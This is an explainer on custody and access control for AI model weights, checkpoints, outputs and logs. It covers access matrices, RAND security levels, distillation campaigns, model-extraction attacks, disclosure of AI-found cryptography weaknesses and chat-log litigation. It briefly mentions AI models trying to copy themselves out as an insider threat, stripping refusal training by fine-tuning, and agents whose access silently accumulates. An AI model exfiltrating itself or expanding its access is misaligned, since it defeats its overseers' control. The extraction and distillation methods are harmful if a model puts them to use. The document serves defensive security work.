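# Custody and access control for AI models and their artifacts

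## What custody of an AI model means

Custody of an AI model means holding the file of trained numbers that makes the model work, and so having the practical power to copy, run, change, share or delete the model. Access rules specify who may do each of these things, with whose approval and for how long. Practical power and permission often don't match. A technician in a data centre may be able to copy a disk he isn't allowed to touch, and the company that owns the model on that disk may have no machine of its own that can run it.

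Most of the vocabulary of custody and access control is older than modern AI. Around 1970, computer scientists began working out how a shared machine should decide which users may open which files. By then, governments had long experience lending secret documents while keeping control of them. AI models add something to protect that is very expensive to make but cheap to use once somebody has it.

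### Weights, checkpoints and the system around them

A language model has an architecture, which specifies the calculations and their order, and weights, the billions of numbers used in those calculations. Training adjusts the weights until the model produces useful text. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, so one training run can produce many of them. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples and produces a new set of weights. Inference means running the finished model on input text to produce output text. It doesn't change the weights, so any number of people can use the same file.

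RAND, an American research organisation, focused its 2024 study of theft from leading AI developers on protecting model weights, because using a stolen model takes far less than building one. Building a model requires training data, research expertise and computing power. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights needs only the architecture, which might be inferred from the weights themselves, and enough hardware to run the model. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). These 2024 prices are out of date, but the argument depends on the gap between the cost of building a model and the cost of using it. RAND knew of one leading model, and perhaps a second, whose weights had already leaked irretrievably.

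The weights of a leading model are easier to protect because they fill terabytes, so copying them takes time and leaves traces. The architecture is harder to protect because an engineer can memorize it. Techniques and design know-how are even harder to contain. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that such insights sit in code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that a brief conversation can be enough to pass some of them on. Custody in the strict sense therefore works well for weights but badly for know-how, because an idea has no single copy that can be locked up.

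A model is also less than the product that people use. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) treats code and weights as components of the model, and processors and the user interface as parts of the larger AI system built on it. A commercial system usually adds account checks, standing instructions, filters on questions and answers, and logs, none of which are in the weights. Whoever copies the weights gets the model without the filters and logs. Any trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests is copied with the weights, but the new holder can try to remove it by fine-tuning.

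### Owner, custodian, operator and user

Suppose a developer trains a model and stores the encrypted weights in a cloud company's data centre. A bank pays to use the model there, and its loan officers ask it to summarise applications. The developer is the owner because it has the legal right to decide what happens to the weights. The cloud company is the custodian because the disks are in its building. The bank's technical team is the operator, and the loan officers are users. The technical team starts and stops the service, writes the standing instructions and decides which staff may log in.

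These roles are set separately for each artifact, meaning any file or record that somebody makes in building or using a model. For the logs of what the loan officers typed, the bank is the owner and the cloud company is still the custodian, and the developer may have no role at all. Encryption can also split custody between two parties. If the developer keeps the key, the cloud company holds a file that it can delete but cannot read. A custodian can also be a person. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for developers facing the most capable spies, requires at least one specially vetted "custodian" to take part whenever two people must jointly approve an operation on the weights.

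The bank might prefer to run the model on its own machines. According to NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, a customer that does this need not share its data with the developer, which matters in finance and health care, but the developer can see less of how people use or misuse the model. The developer still owns the model but no longer has custody of it, and has lost most of its means of checking on it. RAND lists five settings where weights need protection: training, research on trained models, the developer's internal use, public service through an API (an interface through which customers' programs send requests), and this arrangement, in which a separate organisation runs the model independently. A single model can be in all five at once, with different people having access to each copy.

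### The rights, and a matrix to hold them

Custody bundles at least five rights: to read or copy an artifact, to run it, to modify it, to delete it, and to grant any of these to somebody else. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, described the table that security engineers still use to pull such bundles apart. Each row stands for a "domain", a context with powers of its own, such as a user or a running program. Each column stands for an object that needs protection. The cell where they meet lists what the one may do to the other. For the bank's model, a simple version could look like this:

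| | Original weights | Version fine-tuned for the bank | Logs of questions and answers | Decryption key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's security lead | read, delete, grant | delete | none | read, grant |
| Developer's researcher | run, modify | none | none | none |
| Cloud administrator | copy and delete, encrypted file only | copy and delete, encrypted file only | delete | none |
| Bank's technical team | run | run, modify, grant "run" | read, delete, grant | none |
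| Loan officer | run | run | read own entries | none |

Nobody at the bank may read the version tuned for the bank, because that file also contains most of what the developer paid for in the original. A strict rule for the original would protect very little if the rule for the tuned version were lax. The logs have their own column because they hold the model's outputs, and a rule about weights does not settle who may see or reuse those outputs.

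One right in a cell can confer others. Someone who can read the unencrypted weights can copy them, then run, modify or distribute the copy on machines that the matrix doesn't control. Read access to weights therefore comes close to granting every right, while the right to run the model is much narrower. Lampson had already considered commercial programs that a customer could "only call, but not read", such as a compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine instructions) whose seller charges by the number of statements translated. Companies that charge by the token for access to a model sell it in a similar way.

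"Run" access is less certain to stay narrow for a model than for a compiler. Kembery and colleagues divide access in much the same way as Lampson, into aspects of the model, styles of access and groups of people, but they warn that the styles may overlap, since a user with access to one component can sometimes extract information about another. A blank cell in the "read" column therefore means only that the customer has no permission to read the model. Experiments would have to establish whether the customer could still learn part of the content by asking enough questions.

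"Grant" needs the most care. In Lampson's scheme, a domain with "owner" access to an object can give any domain any right over that object. A holder of any other right can pass it on only if it carries a copy flag. Lampson wanted the flag so that an untested program could not give away access it had borrowed. For the same reason, the bank's team above can let a new loan officer run the tuned model but cannot let him read it.

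The current matrix therefore shows who has access to the weights now, but not everyone who might gain it. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 survey, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gives the example of an imaginary O'Hara and a file X. To find out whether O'Hara could ever open the file, one must check whether he has access now, whether he can change the list of those who have access, whether he can change who may change that list, and so on. In an AI company, this chain often ends with people nobody thinks of as having access to the weights, such as the administrators of the login system.

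Revoking access is harder than granting it. Lampson's basic rules did not let an object's owner remove someone else's access. Most systems of the time did allow this, and Lampson called the question unresolved. Saltzer and Schroeder add that when an owner withdraws permission while someone is using a file, cutting that person off immediately may ruin their work, but letting them finish may defeat the purpose of withdrawing it. Model weights add another problem, because removing a right from the access matrix does not affect copies already on someone else's disk. If the developer has published the weights, the matrix no longer controls access to them.

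### Ways of filling in the cells

A developer with thousands of employees and many checkpoints cannot decide each person's access to each checkpoint by hand. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the usual shortcuts in its catalogue of security controls for federal systems. One is role-based access control, which attaches rights to a job and gives them to whoever holds it. For example, every member of the inference team might be allowed to run production models. This makes access easier to manage, but NIST warns that a role can give its members more access than they need. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, recommends role-based and privilege-based limits on access to model weights.

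Attribute-based access control decides requests by a policy rather than by job title alone. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) define it as checking attributes of the person, the object, the requested operation and sometimes the surrounding conditions against that policy. A rule might let a researcher run a checkpoint marked "unreleased" only from an office machine, and only while she belongs to the project that made it. When she changes project, she loses access without anyone having to revoke it. This works only if someone keeps the labels accurate.

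Both methods leave open what a person may do with information once she has it. Under what NIST calls discretionary control, she may share the information and grant her rights to others. Mandatory control forbids both to everyone the policy covers, apart from a few trusted exceptions. It also stops people from choosing the security labels of files they create, which is important for AI because fine-tuning creates new files all the time. Without that rule, an engineer could train a restricted checkpoint for ten minutes and save the result as unrestricted.

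Least privilege means giving every person and program only the rights their task requires. Saltzer and Schroeder defend it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or a stolen password and leaves fewer suspects to examine after an incident. Separation of duties divides a sensitive function so that abuse takes at least two people. In NIST's example, staff who administer access should not also administer the audit records, because they could then grant themselves a right and erase the evidence.

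*Originator Control in Usage Control* (Park and Sandhu, 2002) defines originator control as a policy that requires recipients of a digital object to get the originator's approval before passing it on. A developer that lends a checkpoint to an outside testing firm will usually want this, so that the firm can use the checkpoint but must ask before sharing it with a subcontractor. A contract can easily state this rule, but enforcing it is harder because the firm holds the file on computers the developer doesn't control.

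### Access and flow

Access rules govern who may open a file, while information flow control governs where its contents may travel. NIST distinguishes the two in its catalogue and defines flow control without regard to who later reads the information. For example, an interpretability researcher, who studies a model's inner workings, may need to read the weights every day but have no permission to send them to her laptop. Conversely, a courier may be authorised to move an encrypted drive between two data centres but be unable to read it.

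Thiergart and colleagues build their draft standard around this separation. Programs that need the weights, including those for interpretability research, run inside isolated "Weight Enclaves", and only after they have been tested and cryptographically signed. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth keeps the weights from leaving over the network even if every other defence fails. The limit's strength is that it would restrict a trusted executive as much as a thief, but researchers may find it a nuisance for the same reason. The draft also controls incoming data, which stays in a separate staging area until screening has found no sign of tampering or of text meant to subvert a model.

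Computer scientists have long wanted rules that stay attached to information after its release, which Saltzer and Schroeder call "putting strings on information". One system they describe, ADEPT, tracked the classification of everything a program read and labeled whatever it wrote with the highest level it had read. This works well for checkpoints, since a model fine-tuned from a restricted one would inherit the restriction. But it would also make every answer from a chatbot as secret as the weights used to compute it, so the bank's loan officers could read none of the answers. Someone has to decide, as a matter of policy, that people without access to the weights may read them.

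A system also cannot enforce its flow rules on information that has left it. NIST says this applies to both mandatory and discretionary access control, and that maintaining the restrictions may then require additional means, such as an agreement with the recipient or an inspection of the recipient's systems.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND proposed five security levels to describe how well a system would withstand people who ignore written rules. Each level is defined by the kind of attacker that the system should probably be able to stop.

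| Level | Attacker | Who that includes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, and more experienced ones who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Many individual professional hackers; capable groups when the target is a low priority |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
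| SL4 | Leading state-level institutions in their standard operations | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups; the top countries can mount over 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | The most capable institutions in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations that the strongest states put first |

RAND lists the minimum measures it thinks a system needs at each level, including all the measures from the levels below. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The scale covers insider threats only from SL3 up, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. A developer at SL2 may therefore have little protection against a disgruntled engineer, even if it is fairly safe from opportunistic hackers.

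The levels are based on expert judgement. RAND reports that the 32 people it interviewed from government, the security industry and AI companies largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but differed on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The scale does not specify which models should have which level, and it measures only protection against theft and copying, so a developer could reach SL4 and still sell the model's services to a customer who intends harm.

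RAND says only that a system at SL5, its highest level, "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations, and in 2024 it judged the level impossible to reach. Thiergart and colleagues, writing in March 2026 for an industry task force, describe the adversary as equivalent to a thousand people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge and up to a billion dollars to spend. They also count AI models that try to copy themselves out as a distinct form of insider, though their first draft has no measures specific to that threat. The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. Its draft covers the parts that take longest to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

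## Controlling a model and controlling what it produces

RAND's security levels rate how well a system protects weights from theft, but AI companies have more than weights to protect. Thiergart and colleagues also want SL5 to cover research and software that could help an adversary build a comparable model, inputs that an attacker could poison, and outputs that a rival could learn from. One rule can't cover all of these. For example, leading developers tightly restrict access to their weights but sell outputs to almost anyone who can pay, and both decisions can be sensible.

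### Sorting artifacts before writing rules

An organisation can sort its artifacts by asking what a holder can do with each one, whether the organisation can withdraw access later, and whether the holder could use the artifact to rebuild something more sensitive. The answers below are roughly those for a developer that sells access to a model but keeps the weights private. "Internal readings" are numbers that the model computes while producing an answer, such as the probability it gives to each possible next token.

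| Artifact | What a holder can do | Can the developer withdraw access? | What it can help rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Run, copy and modify the model without filters or logs | Only while every copy is on machines the developer controls | Any output of the model; some of its training text |
| Checkpoints | The same, with a less finished model | As for final weights | The final model, with more training |
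| Fine-tuned versions | Run a specialised model | As for final weights | Most of the original model, if the file is a full copy |
| Training data | Train another model; read private or copyrighted text | Not from anyone who has copied it | A comparable model, given code and computing power |
| Training code | Repeat the developer's methods | Not from anyone who has copied or learnt it | A comparable model, given data and computing power |
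| Outputs | Read them, publish them, train on them | New ones yes, delivered ones no | Some of the model's abilities; scraps of training text |
| Internal readings | See which answers the model nearly gave | New ones yes, delivered ones no | Abilities, from fewer queries than text alone needs; sometimes part of the weights |
| User logs | Read what users typed; trace misuse; train on the answers | Yes, unless someone has exported them | Users' identities; some of the model's abilities |
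| Evaluation findings | Repair a weakness or exploit it | Not from anyone who has understood them | A working attack |

Losing a checkpoint can be more dangerous than losing the finished model. A checkpoint from late in training is a nearly complete model, and the developer may have saved it before teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests.

A fine-tuned version of a model can be a complete set of weights or an adapter, a small file of adjustments that works only in combination with the original model. If the original is private, a stolen adapter is of little use without it. If the original is public, the adapter is the only part left to protect.

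Withdrawing access mostly fails once a copy exists, though a developer can sometimes make the copy worthless. If a tester discovers a phrase that gets past a model's filters, the developer can't make her forget it but can repair the filter so that the phrase no longer works. Evaluation findings are unusual in that they can become much less sensitive on the day of the repair, whereas stolen weights lose value only as better models come out.

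Whether someone can rebuild a model from its outputs depends on how many they have. One summary of a loan application reveals almost nothing about the model that wrote it, but several million answers may be enough to train a competing model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists "capability reconstruction" separately from "model theft" among the risks of letting outsiders test a model, because a tester who never touches the weights could still reproduce much of what the model does. A workable rule for outputs therefore has to specify how many may be released, to whom, and over what period.

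### How outputs can train a rival

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distill their own models to get smaller and cheaper versions. The process requires only questions and the teacher's answers, not the teacher's weights or architecture.

Suppose a text begins "The loan was", and the teacher gives a probability of 0.6 to "approved", 0.3 to "refused" and 0.1 to "repaid". If the trainer can see these numbers, he can adjust the student until its own probabilities match them. In the usual notation, with *p* for the teacher's probability of each possible word *t* and *q* for the student's, training makes this sum as small as possible:

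−Σ *p*(*t*) log *q*(*t*)

The sum is smallest when *q* equals *p*. A trainer who sees only the finished text sees just one word each time, "approved" in about six answers out of ten and "refused" in about three. The trainer makes −log *q*(*t*) small for whichever word appeared, and averaged over many answers, this quantity approaches the same sum. Hiding the probabilities therefore makes distillation slower and more expensive, but the trainer can still get the information.

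If the teacher's answers include worked reasoning, or the steps the teacher takes to search files and run programs, the student learns to imitate those as well as the word choice. The teacher can also help without being imitated, for example by grading the student's attempts or writing exercises for it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China. It said the labs got access through resellers who ran large networks of fake accounts, and that one network had more than 20,000 accounts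 at the same time. It also said the resellers mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers.

Individual requests looked ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and give complete, transparent reasoning, which any customer might write. Anthropic took notice when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and synchronized their traffic. Some of their prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out, which yields training examples of reasoning in bulk.

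Anthropic linked the accounts to particular companies by comparing internet addresses and the technical data attached to each request, and in some cases by checking with other firms that had seen the same activity. For Moonshot, the data matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, the timing matched the company's product plans. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

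The accusations grew during the year. In September, Anthropic accused seven China-based laboratories and attributed a single operation of 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of an article in The Hacker News. That operation was about nine times the February total for all three companies. On September 8, US agencies including the NSA issued an advisory accusing six Chinese firms of model distillation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*.

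In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) covered an earlier accusation in June for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment by then. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the charges an attempt to hold back China's progress. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) report that a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson responded to the September advisory by calling the allegations groundless and describing distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies on this pretext.

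Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate and widespread method, but complains that the labs did it without permission, by using false accounts, breaking its terms of service and getting around its regional restrictions. Lichtenberg (2026), covering the February accusation for Fortune, placed it in a long-running debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. The ministry's reply that everybody distils doesn't address the complaint about false accounts.

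There is much less evidence of how much the practice helped the accused labs. Anthropic wrote that their advances depend "in significant part" on what they took from American models, but a count of exchanges can't establish that. MiniMax might have gained a lot or a little from sending 13 million requests. EconoTimes notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. When American claims turned to Moonshot's Kimi K3 model in July, researchers interviewed in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence, and some also cited the model's own technical innovations. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it sells a competing product and used the February accusation to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China.

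The mass querying matters for custody rules even if its benefit is uncertain, because no protection on the weights would have prevented it. Even a cap on outgoing data, or egress limit, would barely have slowed it, because the system existed to send out answers and these answers amounted to little data. At a thousand tokens per answer and about four characters per token, 16 million answers would come to some 64 gigabytes, a small fraction of a weights file of several terabytes.

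### Findings that anyone might make again

Some outputs are too dangerous to release. They are easy to protect in principle, since a research result may fit in a short document that a few people can keep secret, but someone else may be able to get the same result from a similar model.

Leading developers faced this problem in 2026 with cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's standards for post-quantum cryptography, a newer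 family of methods based on different mathematics and designed to withstand quantum computers.

In a joint statement with two other government bodies on December 2, the NSA confirmed that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use, and said it saw no "immediate and widespread threat" in them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, called the discovery new and valid. Neither the companies nor the US government has named the affected standards.

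Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and the exact timelines of discovery, and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Restricting the documents isn't enough, because a thief might steal the model that found the weaknesses, or a customer or employee might ask the model to find them again. Each company therefore has to control the model's weights and behaviour as well as the written findings.

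All of this covers only the companies' own models. Two laboratories found weaknesses separately, within months of each other, which suggests that a third could too. The announcement may help a rival, who now knows that a search is worth paying for and that the post-quantum standards are the wrong place to look. Keeping quiet has drawbacks too. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes how the lack of detail fed rumours that RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, two methods that much of the internet depends on, were badly compromised or broken.

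On December 2 the NSA told the operators of national security systems to adopt post-quantum encryption immediately. This warned them without revealing which existing methods are weak, because anyone who follows the advice replaces the weak and sound methods alike. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by the middle of 2027, and critical systems earlier. The secret loses value as others do the same, so the companies need to protect it only until enough systems have moved.

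Anthropic has published other results of this kind. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026), released in July, describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a deliberately weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. On November 30 Anthropic published results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the new post-quantum methods. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, the cryptographer Goldwasser (2026) judges that the new quantum attack would need astronomical resources to threaten today's systems. Anthropic seems to publish when an attack is impractical or its target isn't in use, and to hold back when real systems might be at risk. This is a reasonable approach, although outsiders have to trust the company's judgement of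 which findings put real systems at risk.

#### The reported request to pause

According to press reports, the NSA wanted to control the research as well as its results. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a New York Times story based on people familiar with the matter. Some weeks earlier, the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the NSA. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports a request for a pause and adds that it is unclear whether all the laboratories complied. He writes that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the work.

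The NSA's public answers leave open whether it asked the companies to pause or narrow their research. On December 8, Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported that the agency was disputing the story. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, noted the same day that the agency did not say whether it had made such a request. An agency could truthfully deny slowing AI in general and still have asked for a pause in one small field. The companies' joint statement mentions no pause and defends continued testing.

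A pause would make custody easier because there would be no new findings to steal, and a small team gives spies fewer people to recruit. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts caution about disclosure but rejects slowing the research. People trust a cryptographic method because many experts have tried to break it and failed. She also argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories, so a pause would delay defenders while adversaries carried on. Fortune states beside her article that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her in defence of their own testing.

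Her argument is strong if adversaries can soon make the discoveries on their own, but it doesn't address the worry VandeHei describes, that adversaries might steal them instead. Looking for weaknesses early gives defenders a head start if the laboratory has good security, but if its security is poor, the work may end up helping the people it was meant to guard against. Whether laboratories should look for weaknesses therefore depends partly on how well they protect their findings, which outsiders know little about.

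### What the tools for outputs can enforce

Most outputs are neither secret nor dangerous on their own, and the developer wants customers to have them. The developer can still attach conditions, make bulk copying more expensive, or set up a way to recognise the model's text later.

Terms of use are the cheapest tool. They can forbid customers to train competing models, and they let the developer close an offender's account or sue. But they bind only the people who accepted them. According to ClawBeat, the methods in Anthropic's September account include buying users' transcripts from third-party resellers. A laboratory that buys a transcript may have no agreement with Anthropic. If the offender is in another country and uses a false name, the developer may be able to do no more than close the account, and the reseller can open a new one.

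Rate limits cap the number of requests an account can make in a given period, which works against a single customer making excessive requests. But the February campaigns averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, a number an ordinary user can reach in a few months. Any limit low enough to stop those accounts would have annoyed many honest customers. Looking for groups of accounts that behave alike is more effective. Anthropic has built tools to do this and shares technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud companies. It has also tightened identity checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which had been the most common means of gaining access.

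Hiding internal readings has measurable effects. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that a developer who reveals too much can expose some of a model's weights. In the last step of its calculation, a language model multiplies an internal list of perhaps a few thousand numbers by a fixed table of weights to produce a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries. The scores therefore have only as many independent directions as the internal list has numbers. The researchers collected enough score lists to count those directions, which told them the width of the model, and then worked out the table itself, apart from a choice of coordinates.

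The attack cost less than $20 in queries for each of two older OpenAI models, and the researchers estimated that it would cost under $2,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a current product. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. The attack recovers only one of a model's dozens of layers, but it shows that a customer with permission only to run a model may be able to read part of it. It also shows that removing a little-used feature from the interface can largely prevent this.

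Developers also hide the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, because it is excellent training material. This offers limited protection. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers, and Moonshot later tried to extract and rebuild Claude's reasoning traces. A reconstruction may be good enough to train on even if it differs from what the model originally wrote. Anthropic is also working on changes that would make its answers less useful for distillation without making them worse for customers. That will be difficult, since customers and distillers both want clear, correct answers.

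A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple version. Before the model chooses each token, a program uses the preceding token and a secret key to sort the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then slightly raises the scores of the green ones. Readers don't notice the change, but someone with the key can repeat the sorting and count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green each time, 200 tokens written by a person will include about 100 green ones, give or take seven. The chance of such a text containing 140 green tokens is roughly one in a hundred million.

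The watermark does not prevent any use of the text, and it fades if somebody rewrites the text with another model. It also works poorly on short answers and on text that leaves little choice of words, such as a quotation or much computer code. It may still help settle disputes about distillation. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) trained student models on watermarked text and could detect traces of the watermark in the students with high confidence, even when only 5% of the training text carried it. The test is easier when the investigator can examine the student directly, as with published weights.

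Such evidence would reveal more than a count of exchanges, because it bears on what the student learnt from as well as who sent requests. It would not establish how the student's developer got the text, since watermarked answers end up on public web pages, where anyone's crawler might collect them.

### Competing claims on OpenAI's chat logs

The user may want to delete the log of a conversation, the developer may want to keep it for a while to trace misuse, and someone whose work appears in the model's answer may want it as evidence.

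These interests conflicted in a federal court in New York, where the New York Times, other news publishers and authors are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. The publishers argue, among other things, that ChatGPT reproduces their articles, and the logs are an obvious place to look for proof. OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days after a user deleted it. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to remove.

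OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments, but District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place that June. A user who called the order a mass surveillance programme tried to intervene and also failed. OpenAI said that it stored the preserved chats separately from its other data and that only a small, audited legal and security team could access them. The duty to save new chats ended on September 26, 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep most of what it had already saved.

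The parties then disputed access to the logs. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' side a sample of 20 million chats, after removing information that identified the users. OpenAI had wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that touched on the publishers' works, because it estimated that almost all the others were irrelevant. Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026. He gave weight to users having voluntarily sent their messages to OpenAI, and he considered the removal of identifying details and the court's confidentiality rules sufficient protection.

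In access-matrix terms, the court took away OpenAI's right to delete, made the users' right to delete ineffective for several months, and gave a limited right to read to people neither OpenAI nor the users had chosen. None of these changes affected the model weights. Removing names from a chat also protects privacy less than it seems to, because people mention their employers, illnesses and family quarrels in the conversation itself.

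A company's promise to delete users' data is subject to orders of this kind, and the company should tell users so. It can also store less data in the first place. OpenAI said that the preservation order did not affect business customers whose agreements provided that it stored none of their data. However, Anthropic traced the distillation campaigns through request data, payment details and the timing of traffic across thousands of accounts, and a developer that discards such records quickly would find it much harder to notice the next campaign.

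## Deciding who may do what

Courts and users have a say over chat logs, but developers mostly set their own rules for model weights. Those rules can also be much stricter, because very few people need the weights file, even though millions use the answers it produces. A developer can write a policy for weights by reviewing the work people do and finding out how much of it requires the file.

### From tasks to a table of rights

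The company legally owns a model's weights, but a person has to decide, sometimes at short notice, whether an engineer may open a checkpoint. The policy therefore names one accountable owner for each set of weights, perhaps the head of the team that trained the model, and a deputy for when the owner is away. RAND recommends a central inventory of production models with governance and access control, which is a natural place to record the owner's name and the location of every copy. The owner decides which access rights each job carries, but shouldn't also run the login system, so that the two duties stay separate.

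The next step is to list the tasks that need direct access to the weights. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains why this list tends to be too long. Collecting data and training a large model takes many teams, so many people end up with access to the weights. The paper's first line of defence is least privilege, with access lasting only as long as it is needed. One test for each task is whether it would fail if the person doing it could never open the weights file. Most training work would continue, since a program reads and writes the weights while engineers watch its measurements and restart it when it crashes. People who evaluate the model need only its answers. Repairing a damaged checkpoint may require someone to open it, and so may some interpretability research.

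Every other task goes through an interface. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists plans from October 2024 to give researchers easy-to-use tools "without direct access to model weights". Suppose a researcher wants to know whether fine-tuning has changed how a model handles dates. She submits a measuring program, a service runs it where the weights are stored, and she gets back a chart. The service needs limits too, because if it returned any number she asked for, she could copy the whole weights file piece by piece. It might return averages but no raw tables, and limit how much data it returns each day. RAND advises keeping weights on secure servers and off local devices, so read permission for the few people who may still open the file shouldn't include downloading it to a laptop.

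This sample table covers the remaining rights for a developer that trains its own models. The time limits are illustrative. A "weight custodian" is a specially vetted employee whose job includes approving access.

| Account holder | Has at all times | May request | Who must approve | Access ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training engineer | Start and stop training jobs; see measurements | Open one checkpoint to repair it | A weight custodian | After 4 hours |
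| Interpretability researcher | Run approved measuring programs | Open one checkpoint | A weight custodian and the accountable owner | After 8 hours |
| Evaluator | Run the released model through an interface | Run a version without safety training | The accountable owner | When the evaluation ends |
| Weight custodian | Approve other people's requests | Move encrypted weights to another site | A second custodian | After one transfer |
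| Login administrator | Maintain ordinary accounts | Change the list of custodians | The accountable owner and the head of security | After one change |
| Training program | Nothing | Read and write the checkpoints of one run | A training engineer and a custodian | When the run ends |
| Coding agent | Read and edit the code of one project | Run a test job through an interface | The employee responsible for the agent | When the task ends |
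| Chief executive | Run the released model through an interface | Nothing more | Nobody can | Not applicable |

Two of the account holders are software. The training program has the broadest access in the table while it runs, and anyone who can change its code can use that access, for example by adding a line that sends a second copy of each checkpoint somewhere else. Anthropic's 2024 plans therefore combined approval by several people with mandatory review of production code. The aim was for nobody to have permanent, high-level access to the weights.

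A coding agent is an AI model that writes and runs programs with little supervision. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) analyses a laboratory whose internal coding agents can use selected company systems. The laboratory also occasionally gives its deployed model fairly sensitive resources for a particular task, and the model's access can grow over time. Each extension may be sensible at the time, but if none expires, the model ends up with access that nobody would have approved all at once.

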